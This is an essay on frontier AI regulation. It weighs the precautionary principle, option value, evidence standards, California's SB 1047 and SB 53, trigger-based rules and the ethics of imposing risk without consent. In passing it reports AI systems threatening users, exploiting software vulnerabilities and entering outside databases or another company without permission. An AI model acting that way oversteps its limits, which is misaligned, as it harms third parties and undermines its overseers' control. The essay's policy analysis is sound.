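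The reply shows that expert disagreement is not enough to rule out regulation, but it is less successful at showing that costs can be ignored. A government has to decide how much protection to seek before it can look for the cheapest way to provide it, and that decision depends partly on cost. Sunstein's exception doesn't remove costs from the argument either, given how much weight he now puts on the benefits that AI regulation could prevent.

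### Permissionless innovation

The main rival to the precautionary principle holds that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defended this view in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that society can deal with most problems as they arise, and warns that basing policy on worst-case scenarios will prevent the best outcomes. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, similarly argue that precautionary rules for AI would limit innovation and discourage adoption because of exaggerated fears.

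Thierer's case depends on learning by trial and error, which often works very well. Nobody in 1995 could have written sensible rules for the web of 2010, and a requirement to prove each new service safe would have prevented many useful ones. A licensing authority for AI would probably block some harmless models in the same way. Nielsen points out that the benefits and dangers of deep scientific knowledge are often inseparable. Quantum mechanics underpinned both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and few people would have given it up.

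But trial and error works only if people notice the error and survive it. Nielsen lists asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs as inventions that were meant to help but harmed millions of people when governments left them alone. Societies eventually corrected those mistakes at great cost. They could not correct an extinction, and they may be unable to recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

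Thierer accepts that a threat of immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm can justify some precaution, so his disagreement with Gardiner or Steel is narrower than it looks. He wants firmer evidence of danger than they do before the law intervenes. That seems right for most uses of AI, but less so for the few capabilities where a disaster might be the first clear evidence of danger.

### The duties that precaution supports

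The no-excuse version of the principle easily withstands these objections, but it achieves little alone. A limited action version, which applies to realistic catastrophic threats, also withstands them. It supports precautions that remove one way for catastrophe to happen without creating another, and that forgo only modest benefits. Securing model weights fits this description well. So does testing for dangerous capabilities before release, if the testing is quick enough to preserve a developer's lead. A year-long halt that binds only domestic developers does not fit unless the evidence about rivals is weak.

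Under a precautionary approach, a government needs less evidence that a harm is likely, but it still needs some reason to think that the measure will work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall suggests requiring less evidence at the outset when the measure will itself produce more. This is another point in favour of requiring developers to test models and report incidents, since both produce evidence.

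Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe is not justified, at least for frontier models in general, because developers could not meet the requirement and the resulting ban would forgo too many benefits. A shared burden of proof is more defensible. Under a proposal by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, those who want to restrict an activity must offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents must then supply information about it to win approval. For AI, a regulator would name a credible danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and the developer would have to test for it and disclose the results before release. The test results would determine whether the regulator could block the model.

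The burden of proof should be heavier for steps that nobody can undo. Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if a danger emerges, but it cannot recall published weights. A government could therefore reasonably ask for more evidence of safety before an open-weight release than before a hosted one, unless equally capable weights were already public and withholding another set would prevent little harm.

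## Regulating now or waiting for better evidence

A government that accepts the case for precautions still has to choose when to impose them. If it writes detailed rules early, it may require the wrong things and be slow to correct them, but if it waits until the danger is clear, it may act too late to prevent irreversible harm.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the Audio Home Recording Act as an example of a rule that came too early. The US Congress passed it in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Asbestos regulation is the usual example of rules that came too late.

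### The value of keeping a decision open

Suppose a government is considering a strict safety rule that would cost the public $40 billion, mostly through delay, in each of two periods lasting a few years each. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that frontier models are dangerous. If they are, and no rule is in force, they will do $100 billion of harm in the first period and $500 billion in the second, because they will be more capable by then. The rule would prevent all of this harm.

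With no rule, the expected harm is 20 percent of $600 billion, or $120 billion. A permanent rule costs $80 billion, so a government that had to make a final decision now should adopt it. But the government could instead require developers to report test results, at a cost of $1 billion, and impose the strict rule in the second period only if the reports confirm the danger. It would then expect $20 billion of harm in the first period and $8 billion in costs from the later rule (20 percent of $40 billion). With the cost of reporting, the total is $29 billion, which is $51 billion less than the permanent rule. Economists call this saving option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

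Waiting can become the worse choice when harm is irreversible. Suppose, if the models are dangerous, a thief will copy one model's weights during the first period, and a rule adopted in the second will be too late to prevent any harm. Waiting then costs $121 billion, and the government does better to adopt the strict rule immediately.

| Plan | Expected cost if a later rule would work | Expected cost if a later rule would be too late |
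|---|---|---|
| No rule | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| Strict rule now, kept permanently | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Strict rule and reports now, with repeal if the models prove safe | $49 billion | $49 billion |
| Reports now, strict rule later if they confirm danger | $29 billion | $121 billion |

In practice, nobody knows whether a later rule would work. Let q be the chance that, if the models are dangerous, the evidence arrives, the government acts on it, and the rule takes effect in time. The expected cost of waiting is then 121 − 92q billion dollars. The 92q is the expected saving from a successful late rule, which replaces a $500 billion loss with a $40 billion cost in the 20 percent of cases where the models are dangerous. Waiting is better than adopting a permanent rule now if q is above about 45 percent. If the legislature would reliably repeal a rule adopted now once the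 models proved safe, waiting would be better only if q were above about 78 percent.

So waiting looks better when bad laws are hard to repeal. This argument for waiting is weaker than it first appears, because a legislature that is slow to repeal a bad law is probably also slow to pass a good one, which lowers q. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became federal law in 2023. The numbers in the example are invented, but much of the real disagreement about timing can be understood as a disagreement about q.

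### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled how quickly a society should adopt a promising technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date, which would damage every sector using it. The damage would be greater the more capable the technology is by then, and some sectors would be unable to switch back to the old one.

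People learn about the risk of a disaster by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if it is, it will arrive after 20 years on average. Two decades without a disaster then lower the probability that one is coming to about 8 percent, and four decades lower it to about 3 percent.

A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector adopt the new technology when

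yearly gain > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (5 percent), η is the chance that the sector could not switch back (one half), and L is what the sector would lose by being stuck. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. In this model, then, irreversibility is the whole reason for delay.

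The planner starts with the least dangerous sectors and speeds up as disaster comes to seem less likely. In the main example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when it grows by 2.6 percent and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8 percent. By the paper's formula, the faster-growing technology starts to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but takes longer to reach the most dangerous sectors, partly because a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it.

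These results depend on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also have to keep growth below their discount rate of 4 percent, or the benefits would be infinite. Their model therefore cannot represent the 10 or 30 percent growth considered by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner, which many people at frontier companies expect or hope for.

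The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and this assumption matters more for policy. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* accepts the model's logic but questions whether people can discover AI's harms without deploying it. If they can't, a limited trial would be better than a pause, which would teach them little. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave this to future work. For frontier AI, whether learning requires deployment probably depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model helps novices culture a virus, but not how a million users will come to depend on it.

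In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. If regulators lack the information to set such a tax, they can still improve outcomes by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as support for the EU's approach of regulating high-risk uses more strictly.

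However, the model concerns where people use AI rather than who trains it. Keeping an AI system out of hospitals and power stations does not stop a thief from stealing its weights or an agent from breaking into another company during a test. The argument for gradual adoption therefore supports limits on dangerous uses more directly than it supports duties on frontier developers.

### How much evidence to demand

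Waiting for evidence is sensible only if the evidence will come, and whether it will is the main issue in a dispute among AI researchers. In an early version of their *Science* article, published online in 2024, Bommasani and colleagues argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They proposed four milestones, including a blueprint matching policies to different conditions and research on how much AI adds to existing risks.

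Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. The companies that a rule would bind hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Fear of lawsuits already discourages companies from recording dangers, and a government that acts only on strong evidence gives companies another reason not to look for dangers.

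Casper and colleagues add that existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Casper and colleagues also criticise the four milestones as too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them, and object that the 2024 article did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors.

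They compare the demand for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics, quoting a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that such demands can be an excuse, but not that they are one here. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. For the worst AI risks, much of the evidence does not exist yet. Their argument about incentives is stronger, and it applies even if everyone calling for evidence is sincere.

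Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document and report things, much like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list fifteen process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

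The two sides are close on this point. The *Science* version of the article says that policy should help generate evidence as well as be based on it. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments should help researchers form a scientific consensus, including on what remains uncertain. Neither side would have a government wait for proof of catastrophe before requiring developers to report incidents.

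They still differ over what should happen if the evidence stays thin. Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 standard would leave a strict rule on hold. Casper and colleagues consider ignorance a legitimate but not necessarily decisive reason to postpone such a rule, and they do not say what would outweigh it. One answer, suggested by the option-value example, is that a government should be less willing to wait when the harm would be irreversible or when developers could withhold the evidence, because both lower q.

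### California's attempt to gather evidence first

California had much of this argument over SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He questioned whether the law should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk environments, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote.

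Only the last of these is a reason to wait. If small models may be just as dangerous, the remedy is a wider law, or one whose scope regulators can change. Regulating uses instead of models would be a different policy, and Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it would fail because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users once developers had built an unsafe system.

The governor's doubts about the threshold had some basis. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, its state-of-the-art reasoning system. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but it shows how quickly a number in a statute can go out of date. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should define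 which models a law covers, because it can revise a definition faster than a legislature can. An outdated threshold would have left gaps, but the law would still have covered the most expensive models.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* then recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", which lawmakers used in SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The law is meant to produce information for later policy, so it closely resembles the cheap reporting duty in the example above.

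Before passing SB 53, California legislators weakened it as a source of evidence. A State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another amendment replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for models used only inside a company with confidential summaries to the state. Narrowing the incident reports seems the most damaging change, because a government that learned of a theft of model weights before anyone was hurt might still have time to act. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

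Singer and colleagues report that, a year after California's SB 53 passed, several risks had gone from hypothetical to documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and had entered outside databases without permission. It is less clear how much of this evidence the law produced, since some of what companies send to the state is confidential and the victims of some of the best-known incidents would have noticed them anyway. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but say that California still needs stronger independent evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement. The state also has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be and which incident reports to prioritize.

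The report is well informed, but it is not an outside audit. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote both the report and the *Science* article, has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another co-author of the report, now works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

Eight days after the report appeared, California's officials proposed the government-set baseline and shutdown power. This roughly follows the option-value argument for starting with a low-cost duty and adding a stricter rule once the danger is clearer. The approach has worked tolerably so far because the incidents of 2026 were serious enough to be noticed but still survivable. But the stricter rule is still only a proposal more than two years after the veto, and that delay would be dangerous if the next incident were much worse.

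### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, have turned the case for keeping options open into a general strategy. They argue that governments should avoid strict regulation for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate well later. Their case depends on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
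2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The fourth assumption makes the strategy urgent. If a government could hire experts and set up secure testing in a month, it could safely wait for the danger to appear. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to start collecting information, protecting whistleblowers, recruiting technical staff and helping companies secure their model weights. Much of this would place little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

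They also oppose federal laws that would override state rules before Congress has decided what to replace them with. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation. The ban would only have removed options, and Congress would have found it hard to reverse.

The strategy is radical mainly in how much Winter and Bullock want governments to spend. In their April text, they recommend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", though they change "almost unlimited" to "extraordinary" in a later version. They reason that even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would repay the cost many times over. This argument is incomplete, because a measure might improve the transition only slightly, and the same money might do more good elsewhere. Break-even analysis applies to public spending as much as to rules, and it would probably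 still favour much larger budgets for testing and technical staff, since current budgets are tiny compared with what is at stake.

One objection is that the strategy suits the companies, which would supply some information and otherwise carry on while taxpayers paid for the preparations. Bullock's appearance on the Future of Life Institute podcast, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, covered "industry convenience concerns". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with all the recommendations (Clark 2026, *Import AI 456*). His support suggests that the strategy requires little of companies, which is a problem if dangerous models arrive before the preparations are complete. It does not show that the strategy is wrong, since cheap and useful measures should appeal to companies too.

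Winter and Bullock answer that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway, because a moratorium or a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That may still be true of bans. But by the end of 2026, officials in California and members of Congress were proposing shutdown powers, so people who want stricter rules are no longer choosing only between building capacity and demanding measures that have no chance of passing.

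A more serious objection is that the strategy does not say when to act. Bullock (2026) concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become advanced enough for national security to require regulation. Without an agreed point, opponents of a rule can always say that it is too early. The strategy also omits some of the authority a government would need. Winter and Bullock decided against recommending broader emergency authority because they fear that governments would abuse it. Clark thinks that even the milder powers they recommend are easier to abuse than they suggest, since a determined government can stretch an authority well beyond what its drafters intended. These fears are reasonable, but a government that learned of a danger it had no authority to stop would still need a new statute.

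### Rules with a trigger fixed in advance

If-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, answer part of this objection. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules. For example, a legislature could require that if a model enables untrained people to complete a particular dangerous laboratory procedure much more often than they could with a search engine, its developer keep the weights on secured servers and obtain outside approval of its safeguards before release. Until a model reached that point, the developer would only have to run the test and report the result.

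The legislature would debate how much evidence is enough before anyone knew which company would reach the trigger first, and it would not need to pass another law in an emergency. In the earlier example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that evidence of a real danger arrives in time, but only a 50 percent chance that the legislature then acts quickly enough. Then q is 40 percent, and a permanent rule now is better than waiting. If the rule is already law and only has to be triggered, q rises to 80 percent. Waiting then costs about $47 billion, which is less than the cost of any plan that imposes the strict rule immediately.

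Companies' safety frameworks already contain such conditions, but a company can drop its own, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Only the legislature can withdraw a condition set by statute. It might do so under pressure, but it would have to act openly, even to exempt a single company.

A trigger works only if the test for it is reliable. Casper and colleagues' worry about evidence applies here too, because a developer that runs its own test has a reason to run it badly. A legislature could reduce this problem by treating any model without an adequate independent test as having met the trigger, so that developers would gain nothing by avoiding one. A legislature may also choose the wrong trigger, because it has to guess years ahead which capability will matter, and the rules would not respond to a danger that nobody thought to list. An agency with the power to revise the list could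 correct some of these mistakes, but this would reopen the argument about when to act.

If a model can become much more capable between tests, legislators also need to set the trigger below the dangerous level and accept some false alarms. Otherwise it will sometimes go off too late. For harms that begin with the theft or publication of weights, even a low trigger may not help unless the weights are already secure when the test reveals the danger. The law therefore has to require basic security from the start, while the more expensive safeguards can wait for the trigger.

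## Imposing risk on people who have not consented

Under cost-benefit analysis, a government adopts a standard if the total gains exceed the total losses, regardless of who gains or loses. Suppose a new model will be worth $100 billion to its developer's customers and will lead to about 5,000 deaths among people who never use it. At $10 million per life, the deaths count as a loss of $50 billion, so by this test a rule that blocked the release would do more harm than good. Many people would still say the developer had wronged those it put in danger. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that such a calculation makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for one's own benefit and exposing somebody else to it.

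### The argument from consent

People who think this distinction matters can argue for safety standards even where the cost-benefit sum goes against them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier developers expose everyone to a risk of grave harm.
2. The people at risk have not agreed to it and cannot leave.
3. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk without a justification that each of them could accept.
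4. A private company's own judgement that the risk is worth taking does not supply one.

If all four are true, developers owe it to the people at risk to meet a standard that somebody else has set.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, but notes that the driver asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks the higher stakes make Altman's duty of restraint even stronger than the driver's. But the possible benefits are also much greater than five minutes saved, because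 a frontier model could do a great deal of good, some of it for the people it endangers.

The first premise requires evidence that the models pose more than a bare possibility of harm. Häggström accepts that nobody would need to worry about a 10^-30 chance of GPT-5 ending civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe.

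The second premise is hard to deny. Schiff, in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguishes explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. A person who accepts a chatbot's terms of service explicitly agrees to something, but not for her neighbours. Political philosophers sometimes infer tacit consent from the fact that people stay in a country they could leave, but nobody can escape a pandemic or a hostile AI system by moving. That leaves hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. Most of the philosophical dispute is about what those conditions are, and so about the third premise.

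*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that those who want to build artificial general intelligence must show that the risks are manageable, although it does not call for a ban. Häggström also places the burden of proof on developers. The argument from consent gives a moral reason for this, since people who impose a risk on others owe them an explanation, but it does not settle how much proof developers owe.

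### Why neither a ban on risk nor payment for it is enough

Robert Nozick's theory of rights is a natural source for a defence of the third premise, because he held that there are things nobody may do to another person, however much good would result. But Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, saw that risk is a problem for such a theory, because it is unclear whether a right not to be killed includes a right not to face a small chance of being killed.

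If even the slightest chance of harming someone violates their rights, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. The obvious solution is to set a threshold of probability below which a risk violates no rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Nozick doubted that a believer in rights could defend such a threshold. In the tradition he was writing in, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If no certain harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities of harm should be too small.

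Another possible fix is to permit any risk as long as whoever imposes it compensates the victims. Nozick rejected this too. A company that may take what it wants and pay only for the loss keeps the whole gain from the transaction, whereas in a voluntary sale the other side could have bargained for a share. Some harms would also frighten people even if they were sure of compensation, and those who were afraid but escaped harm would receive nothing. A further difficulty with AI is that some victims might die, and nobody could then compensate them.

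Later philosophers have not done much better with either repair. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines both and finds that a right against risk seems doomed unless someone can say which level of risk matters morally, and why. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes instead that it is wrong to risk more harm than people could realistically repair. This limit would separate a model that might delete customers' files from one that might help cause mass death. But every driver risks causing a death, which nobody can repair, so the limit must also account for probability or it would forbid driving.

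### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that other considerations can override it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, exchange can justify overriding the right. One person may drive and endanger her neighbour, and in return the neighbour may drive and endanger her. Because people in a modern society exchange many different risks and benefits, Hansson applies this idea to the whole system of exchanges. On his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

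One objection is that ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to, such as the risk from other people's driving. But people put up with that risk because nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and also because drivers need licences and insurance and must obey speed limits. The comparison with driving is therefore a better argument for safety standards than against them.

Frontier AI does not fit the pattern of mutual risk, because a handful of companies can endanger everyone else and hardly anyone can expose those companies to a similar danger. People would have to receive benefits in return for the risk instead, and these are uneven. An office worker in London may get a useful assistant and, later, better medicine. A farmer with no internet connection faces the same chance of dying in a global catastrophe but has so far gained very little.

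Whether the arrangement works to the farmer's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a world without advanced AI, she might still gain in the long run, for example from a malaria vaccine. But if the alternative is the same AI with its weights properly secured, the missing security saves the developer money and does nothing for her. Hansson's test therefore strongly supports precautions that remove risk while barely reducing the benefits. It is less clear whether the test supports precautions that would delay the vaccine. A developer might also try to pass the test by sharing its profits widely instead of making its models safer, and the test as stated does not rule this out.

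### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the closest match to the third premise. On this view, an action is right only if people could justify it to everyone affected, under principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time and give priority to the strongest, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example, in which a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering agonising electric shocks and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching.

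It is less obvious how strong a complaint someone has about a mere risk. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that we should judge complaints *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the view with Frick's example of a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. A second would give each child, independently, a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.

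If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. Someone who cared only about one child, whichever child that was, would therefore choose the second vaccine for her. Frick concludes that the second vaccine is justifiable to each child, though about 1,000 of them will die.

Other contractualists judge complaints *ex post*, by how people fare in the outcome. At least one child is practically certain to die from the second vaccine, and a child who dies has a far stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg. On this view, we should choose the first vaccine.

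Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot one hostage, Zeta, whose box is too thin to stop a bullet, or shoot at the other 25. Their boxes would save their lives, but they would be left disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. A contractualist should save Zeta. But if the boxes were opaque, nobody would know who was in the thin one. Each hostage's expected value would then be about 9.62 if the villain fired at the thin box and 9.52 if he fired at the others, so on Frick's view we should let him kill whoever is in the thin box. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change whom we save.

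The example bears on AI because developers cannot know whom a dangerous model would kill. On the ex ante view, this ignorance makes the risk easier to justify. Steuwer tries to avoid that conclusion by separating two kinds of ignorance. If a toxic cloud would kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, that person already exists and is certain to die, so she has a full complaint even though nobody can identify her. If a truly random process would pick the victim, no particular person is certain to die, and each person's complaint is small. Many harms from AI are probably a mixture of the two, since a person's age or city might partly determine whether an attack would kill her.

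*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why the eventual victims of a useful but risky practice should receive compensation. If imposing the risk was fair to everyone beforehand, the people harmed seem to have no remaining complaint.

### Eight million deaths or a small chance of extinction

A thought experiment shows how these accounts differ. Suppose that developing an AI system exposes each of the world's eight billion people to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death and makes the survivors somewhat richer. In one case, the risks are independent, so about eight million people die, almost certainly within 10,000 of that number. In the other, there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies and a 0.1 percent chance that everybody does. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

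| Account | Independent risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counting expected deaths | 8 million | 8 million |
| A right against any risk of death | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Acceptable only if each person gains overall and the system is equitable | The same, but nobody would be left to compensate if it went wrong |
| Ex ante contractualism | Acceptable if each person's gain outweighs a 0.1 percent risk of death | The same |
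| Ex post contractualism, with complaints discounted for probability | Forbidden | Possibly acceptable |
| Ex post contractualism, without discounting | Forbidden | Forbidden |

For someone with 40 years left to live, a 0.1 percent chance of death is an expected loss of about 15 days. If AI gave everyone a benefit worth more than that, Frick's ex ante reasoning would seem to allow either gamble, even the one that might end humanity.

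On the discounted ex post view, a modest benefit might justify the chance of extinction but not the eight million deaths, a result that few people worried about extinction would welcome. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists rank people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, then discount the complaint of whoever is worst off by the chance that she escapes harm. With independent risks, the worst-off person is virtually certain to die, and so are several million people ranked after her, so their complaints keep nearly full strength. With a shared risk, even the worst-off person has only a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so her complaint is discounted almost entirely.

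Contractualists could refuse to discount outcomes by their probability. Zameska describes ex post versions of contractualism on which people must consider an outcome's full value, however unlikely it is. These versions rule out both gambles, but they also rule out any activity with even a remote chance of killing someone, which again includes driving through town.

None of these accounts gives a reason to think extinction worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, except that nobody could repair it. Scanlon's theory excludes impersonal reasons, such as the value of humanity's survival, because they are not any individual's complaint. Counting deaths gives no such reason either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if all deaths count equally, a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die is better than a 1-in-1,000 chance that one does, because it has half the expected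 deaths. Giving extra weight to the largest disasters requires a further reason, such as the loss of all future generations.

California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harms that build up over thousands of small incidents. That choice may make sense for a regulator with limited staff, but the objection to imposing risk without consent does not support it. If criminals used a model to help them kill people, each victim would be wronged as much whether they were killed one at a time or all at once.

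### People who would gain from AI

Precautions can also harm people who have not consented. A patient with a fatal disease might have a chance of survival 10 percentage points higher if a developer released its model without further testing. Her claim to an early release is a hundred times as strong as anyone's complaint about a 0.1 percent risk of death. If the strongest individual claim prevails, however many people have weaker ones, hers could justify exposing eight billion people to that risk.

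Hardly anyone would accept this. The natural response is to let the number of people at risk count, but then the argument depends on a cost-benefit calculation. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes this criticism of contractualism in general. She concludes that many contractualist principles seem to be forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if we applied them to everyday conduct that puts others at some risk.

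I think of her criticism as limiting the argument from consent rather than refuting it.

Even if the number of people affected has to count, it still matters who bears a risk and who benefits from it. A developer cannot use the patient's claim to justify skipping a cheap safeguard that would not have delayed her treatment. When a precaution would cause a long delay, both the people put at risk and the patients who would have to wait have serious claims, and lack of consent alone does not settle whose should prevail.

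### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

If consent meant that each person could refuse, one objector could stop any project that affected everyone. Häggström reports Hansson's view that anything less should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit large technologies, but that AI companies still need democratic consent from the population. He wants this consent to come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

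Few laws meet that condition. Voters rarely choose a government for its aircraft safety policy, yet most people accept that elected legislatures may set aviation rules. It seems enough that legislators can set the level of risk, explain their decision, and lose office over it.

Companies lack the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, and they have a stake in the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic bodies. Their main subject is military AI, but they draw on a more general principle from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and society decides how much of it to accept.

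Measuring a risk is not always separate from judging whether it is acceptable. Starr recommended an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power, though others were free to reject his advice. Measurement also requires choosing which harms to measure. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that researchers and organisations in the field tend to describe its goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, although a simpler definition would cover any harm that AI causes. A company that tests whether its model can help with biological weapons, but not whether it can help with fraud, has already made a judgement about which harms matter.

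Experts can also be wrong, and outsiders have to allow for that. Suppose experts put the risk from a model at one in a million. An outsider who sees a 1 percent chance that they are badly mistaken, and that the true risk is one in ten, should put it at about one in a thousand. Nearly all of her estimate comes from the chance of expert error. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* makes the same general point about complex technologies. A public that is more worried than the experts therefore need not be irrational.

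Physicists faced a similar problem before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the Franco-Swiss border. A few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), no lawsuit over the collider had produced a ruling on the merits. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, has legal immunity in its host countries. Every potential expert witness also had a personal stake, either a career in physics or a fear of being killed. Johnson suggests that judges who cannot assess the physics could still examine the scientists' work for carelessness, credulity and bias. A regulator could examine a developer's safety claims for the same faults.

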